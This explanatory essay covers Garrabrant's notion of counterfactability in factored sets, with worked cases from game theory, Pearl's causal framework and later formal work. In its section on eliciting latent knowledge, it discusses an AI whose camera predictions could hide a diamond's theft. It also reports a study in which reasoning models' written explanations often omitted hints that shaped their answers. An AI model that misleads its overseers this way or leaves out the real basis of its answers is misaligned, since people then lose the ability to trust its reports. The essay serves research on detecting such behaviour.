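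For example, suppose Ann and Bob share a fair coin, and Ann has a second fair coin of her own. Ann cooperates if either coin lands heads, and Bob cooperates if the shared coin lands heads. "Ann cooperates" therefore has the same form as "switch 1 or switch 2 is on". A player gets 5 points if both cooperate, 3 if both defect, 7 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

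| What we take "Ann cooperates" to mean | Chance that Bob cooperates | Ann's expected points |
|---|---|---|
| The shared coin lands heads | 1 | 5 |
| Ann's private coin lands heads | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| A random draw by the evidential rule | 2/3 | 3.33 |

"Ann defects" requires both coins to land tails. This is a cylinder event, so it needs no filling in. Bob defects too, which gives Ann 3 points. She should therefore cooperate on the first and third readings and defect on the second. All three readings use events no later than "Ann cooperates". A fourth reading also meets this condition. In it, the private coin lands heads and the shared coin lands tails, and Bob is certain to defect. The formal conditions give no reason to prefer any of the four readings.

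In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. When Filan raised the case of a perfect predictor, Garrabrant said he would treat "what you do" as a single variable, shared by the filling of the boxes and the player's choice. If we make that variable a factor, "the player takes only the closed box" is a cylinder event, and the money is in the box. Someone who draws a graph with separate nodes for the prediction and the choice can instead apply the causal rule to the choice alone, so that the player sets the choice and the prediction stays the same.

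For less extreme cases, Garrabrant advises examining how the agent actually reaches its decision and adding only the details that the description of the action seems to have lost. He gives no procedure for this. His proposal rules out counterfactuals that disturb something orthogonal to the action, but it leaves open which part of the action's history the agent should regard as its own choice.

Pearl's do-operator avoids the choice by excluding vague actions. It can set several variables at once, but not "set X to 2 or 3", because the altered model would have no unique solution. Pearl considers extending it with *imaging*, the philosopher David Lewis's method of moving the probability of each excluded world to the worlds most similar to it. His example is a town with three restaurants, where diners wish they had told their taxi driver to avoid restaurant 1. One driver in ten always goes to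 restaurant 3, while the others go to restaurant 1 eight times in nine and otherwise to restaurant 2. Conditioning on "restaurant 2 or 3" gives restaurant 2 a probability of 0.5. Imaging gives it 0.9 if each driver keeps their own preferences, because 90% of drivers would never choose restaurant 3. Garrabrant's evidential rule would also give 0.5, since it redraws the driver along with the destination. Pearl regards the lack of an answer from the do-operator as a useful warning that the instruction is ambiguous. On the structural view he describes, the chance of a good meal lies between the chances at the two restaurants, and a single number requires a model of how drivers behave when they have fewer options. Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, compute a single number by taking a weighted average over the altered models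 that make the disjunction true.

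## Does the idea work for real events and for the outputs of AI systems?

A commenter on "Counterfactability" applied the idea to a larger event by asking what would have happened if there had been a snowstorm in Vermont last night. If we suppose the storm but hold the previous day's weather fixed, we keep the conditions that ruled the storm out. Garrabrant's approach avoids this conflict by letting the storm's history change along with the storm. But light can travel halfway around the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, so almost everything that happened on Earth before the storm could have influenced it. The commenter asked whether a counterfactable event would then have to specify nearly the whole state of the world at some moment.

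A large history doesn't always have this consequence. With a thousand switches, the event "at least one switch is on" has all thousand in its history, yet "switch 1 is on" is a cylinder event inside it that fixes only one. "An even number of switches are on" has the same history, but any cylinder event inside it must fix all thousand, because one free switch could change whether the number is even. The consequence therefore depends on how much of the history one must fix to guarantee the event. A storm an hour away is more like the first case, but the objection is serious for a storm a month away, which is more like the second because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow.

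### Garrabrant's replies

Garrabrant's main answer was that the essay describes agents who choose a policy before learning anything. Agents who have already learned something need *conditional counterfactability*. For example, two prisoners can take as given everything that happened before the guards separated them, which leaves much smaller histories to consider.

Garrabrant did not write out a definition, but we can build one from his 2021 work. Let K be the event that everything we know is true. We can call E counterfactable relative to W given K if every partition X is orthogonal to W given both E and K whenever the history of X within K is contained in the history of {E, not-E} within K. When K contains every world, this is the original definition.

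Ann and Bob's coins illustrate the change. "Ann cooperates" was ambiguous because either the shared coin or her private coin could bring it about. Once Ann knows that the shared coin landed tails, she can cooperate only if her private coin lands heads, so the event is counterfactable. Bob is then certain to defect, so Ann gets 0 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting. The question now has a definite answer, but only because conditioning removed the link between the players that made their case interesting.

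Knowledge can also make a counterfactual less definite, or impossible to suppose. "Switch 1 is on" is a cylinder event, and supposing it in world 011 leads to 111. But if we know that at least two of the three switches are on, switch 1 can't vary independently of the others given that knowledge, so its history grows to include all three. The surgery can now lead to 110, 101 or 111, so the state of switch 2 is no longer definite. Much of what people know about the weather has this form, since a thermometer reading depends jointly on a vast number of molecules. And if we know enough about yesterday to be sure that no storm followed, a storm is impossible given K, so we can't suppose one.

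Garrabrant also suggested reasoning in a high-level model of the world, where histories are more manageable. Such a model needs fewer factors. Describing the storm more coarsely within the same factored set would not help much, because "there was a snowstorm" is already coarse and still has an enormous history. The factors also have to be independent, so "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on" could not both be factors of a simplified switch model, since both depend on switch 2. Garrabrant gave no rule for choosing the model. *Factored space models* defines what it means for a factored set to fit a probability distribution over observations, but many factored sets can fit the same distribution. One of them always has a single factor whose values are the observations themselves. In that model, an event is counterfactable relative to W only if it already determines W.

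He also suggested treating counterfactability as a matter of degree. We could keep adding details to an event until it approximately screens off its history from what we care about. Garrabrant didn't say how to measure the approximation. One candidate is the average information, in bits, that the event's history gives about W once we know the event happened. By the fundamental theorem, an event is counterfactable exactly when this quantity is zero under every distribution that makes the factors independent.

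Under a single distribution, however, a low value can be misleading. Suppose an event can come about in 1,000 equally likely ways, and only one leads to disaster. Knowing which way it came about gives, on average, only about 0.011 bits of information about whether disaster follows, so by this measure the event is nearly counterfactable. But the chance of disaster ranges from 0 to 1 depending on which way the event came about. Someone checking a system for rare but dangerous behaviour would want to measure that range instead.

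Another commenter disputed the objection's premise, arguing that our world is highly modular and much less entangled than other possible worlds. On this view, a false supposition requires more and more coincidences as one examines it more closely, so it becomes less probable. This improbability can be measured in bits, with a one-in-1,024 coincidence adding ten. The argument fits with treating counterfactability as a matter of degree, but it doesn't shrink histories as Garrabrant defines them, since a history must determine whether the event happens even in very unlikely worlds.

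Only the first of the three replies comes close to a formal definition. No title in GreaterWrong's index after November 2022 mentions counterfactability.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Garrabrant also applied the idea to an AI system that produces an output by a process nobody understands. He had in mind a problem from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. The report describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of a camera. The predicted video would look fine, even if the model's internal state represented the theft. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means getting the model to report such information.

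Training the model on questions that people can answer may not be enough. When a person watching the video would be right, a model that reports the information it has gives the same answers as a model that reports what the person would believe, so training on those cases can't distinguish the two.

Garrabrant treats each possible output as an event whose history is all the information and computation that went into it, though he regards this as a deep analogy, not a literal use of the definition. An output always leaves out some of its history, which is harmless unless the missing details concern something we care about. We would like the output to screen off its own history from W. If it doesn't, the system could add notes. Each combination of output and notes is a more specific event than the output alone, and with the right notes it would be counterfactable. Garrabrant's intuition is that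 producing such notes shouldn't be very hard, because the system already has all the information and someone only needs to extract it. As with vague actions, a counterfactable E′ no later than E always exists.

The vault is one possible test. Suppose there are two factors, whether the diamond is in place and whether someone has tampered with the camera, and the video shows a diamond if either is true. This condition has the same form as "switch 1 or switch 2 is on". Let W record only whether the diamond is in place.

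| Notes added to a video that shows the diamond | Counterfactable relative to W? | Do they settle whether the diamond is there? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| "The camera is untouched" | yes | yes |
| "The diamond is gone" | yes | yes |
| "Someone tampered with the camera" | yes | no |

The last row is a problem for the argument. "Someone tampered with the camera" is a cylinder event that fixes one factor, so it screens off its own history, as the 2022 definition requires. But that history doesn't include the diamond, which is what we most want to know about. The original output's history did include the diamond, but the more specific event has a smaller history, so it can meet the definition without settling whether the diamond is there.

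Garrabrant's 2021 definition for partitions handles this case better. It applies to all the possible combinations of output and notes at once and requires them to screen off everything that determines which combination occurs. That includes whether the diamond is in place, because an untouched camera shows a diamond only if there is one. Notes therefore fail the 2021 test if they report only on tampering, but pass if they always say whether the diamond is in place.

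### What a complete record leaves out

A complete record of the computation satisfies both definitions. A commenter pointed out that one could make the output counterfactable by attaching the whole program trace, meaning the result of every intermediate step. The trace would help very little if nobody knew which function of it shows whether the system is deceiving us, and the commenter suspected that finding this function is the main part of the problem.

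Garrabrant agreed. He had written in the essay that he was being sloppy in treating the output and our understanding of it as the same thing, and he replied that our understanding, rather than the output, should screen off the history. This states the goal better but gives up what made the argument attractive, the guarantee that a suitable E′ always exists among events the system could report. There may be no suitable E′ among the distinctions a reader can draw.

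Suppose the video shows a diamond in the vault. The trace has two digits, one for the diamond and one for tampering, but a reader can tell only whether they match. If they match, both must be 1, so the diamond is in place. If they differ, the reader can't tell whether the diamond is in place or gone, even though the trace contains the answer.

Notes in ordinary language are easier to read than a trace, but their wording can mislead. In the formal argument, a note stands for the set of worlds in which the system would write it, whatever its words mean. If a system writes "the camera is untouched" both when this is true and when it isn't, the note doesn't rule out tampering, though a reader who believes the words will think it does.

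The reasoning that many language models write before answering is the closest existing thing to such notes, and there is evidence that it is often incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer in the presence of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In these cases the hint was part of the answer's history, but most of the written explanations left it out. The figures may not carry over to models newer than early 2025, or to tasks that need long reasoning, since these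 questions did not require the models to work through the hint in writing.

### Independence and time after 2022

Garrabrant ends his remarks on AI systems by defining Y as a good summary of X if Y screens off X from everything one cares about. *Factored space models*, which he wrote with five co-authors, contains a simple example, though it doesn't use the term "good summary". The example has three variables: a list of numbers, their mean, and a third quantity equal to the mean plus some independent noise. Once we know the mean, the individual numbers give no further information about the third quantity, so the mean is a good summary for anyone who cares only about that quantity. No causal graph with these three variables as nodes captures exactly the independences among them, but a factored set can.

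The paper also strengthens the fundamental theorem. Two variables are orthogonal if they are independent throughout some small region of the distributions that make the factors independent, so one doesn't have to check every such distribution. An independence that holds only when a coin is exactly fair does not meet this condition. The paper mentions an interest in applying such ideas to the inner workings of neural networks but does not develop it. Its theory covers independence and time, and it defines no interventions or counterfactuals.

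*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025) extends the theory to infinitely many factors and to continuous quantities, which a realistic model of the weather would need. The main difficulty is conditioning, because a continuous quantity such as temperature usually has probability zero of taking any exact value, so one can't define a history separately for each value. Mayer instead defines the histories for all values together, ignoring differences that have probability zero, and proves a version of the fundamental theorem for them.

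With finitely many worlds, the mixing test in the definition of history is enough to make two groups of factors independent given an event. This can fail for continuous variables. Mayer constructs one for which each set of worlds sharing a value passes the test, but the two factors are dependent given the variable. In one version, two events each have a conditional probability of about 0.508. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability 0.258, but the actual probability is 0.254. Extending counterfactability to such variables will require a stronger condition than the mixing test.

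Mayer's theory can also help infer causes from data. Suppose that V₁ is independent of V₁ + V₂, and that this is not a numerical coincidence. The histories of V₁ and V₁ + V₂ then have no factor in common. But V₁ is the sum minus V₂, so every factor in the history of V₁ must be in the history of the sum or of V₂. Since none is in the history of the sum, all of them are in the history of V₂, and V₁ is no later than V₂. Under mild assumptions, this makes V₁ an ancestor of V₂ in the causal graph. Mayer says only that one can define interventions for causal models, and refers to other work. How to extend the theory to continuous-time processes is still unclear.

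### Counterfactual spaces

A separate line of work does treat interventions and counterfactuals in detail. In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) assign probabilities to pairs of outcomes, one from the actual world and one from a counterfactual world. These probabilities determine how much information the worlds share. The worlds can range from independent, like two separate coin tosses, to synchronised, where knowing one world tells us everything about the other.

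In one example from Park and colleagues, 90% of patients with a disease survive. The chance that a patient survives in both the actual and the counterfactual world is 0.89, and the chance of dying in both is 0.09. Someone who survives in the actual world therefore has about a 99% chance of surviving in the counterfactual one, and someone who dies has a 90% chance of dying there too. Nobody has intervened in either world. They use such cases to argue that counterfactuals and interventions are separate concepts, whereas Pearl builds his account of counterfactuals on interventions.

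To add interventions, they describe each world by a set of coordinates. The model includes, for every group of coordinates, the probabilities that would result from setting those coordinates to given values. An intervention in one world cannot change the probabilities of events in the other, although it can change how the two worlds are related. In a second example, a student skips a revision class and fails the exam. The chance of passing in the counterfactual world is about 18% if the student is again free to choose whether to attend, and about 24% if someone makes the student attend.

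Garrabrant's surgery also changes a group of coordinates, but it copies all the others exactly from the actual world. Supposing a counterfactable event that has already happened changes nothing he cares about. In the exam example, by contrast, a student who attended and passed has only about a 91% chance of passing in a counterfactual world where someone makes the student attend, because the two worlds share much about the student and the exam but not everything that affects the result. Allowing such differences suits the snowstorm example, since few people who imagine a storm in Vermont mean that every gust of wind elsewhere would have been the same.

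Park and colleagues do not cite Garrabrant, and their framework does not remove the ambiguity that concerned him. Their interventions assign a probability distribution to the chosen coordinates. "Switch 1 or switch 2 is on" doesn't specify a distribution, so the modeller must decide how likely each of the three combinations that make it true is, for example by using Garrabrant's evidential rule.
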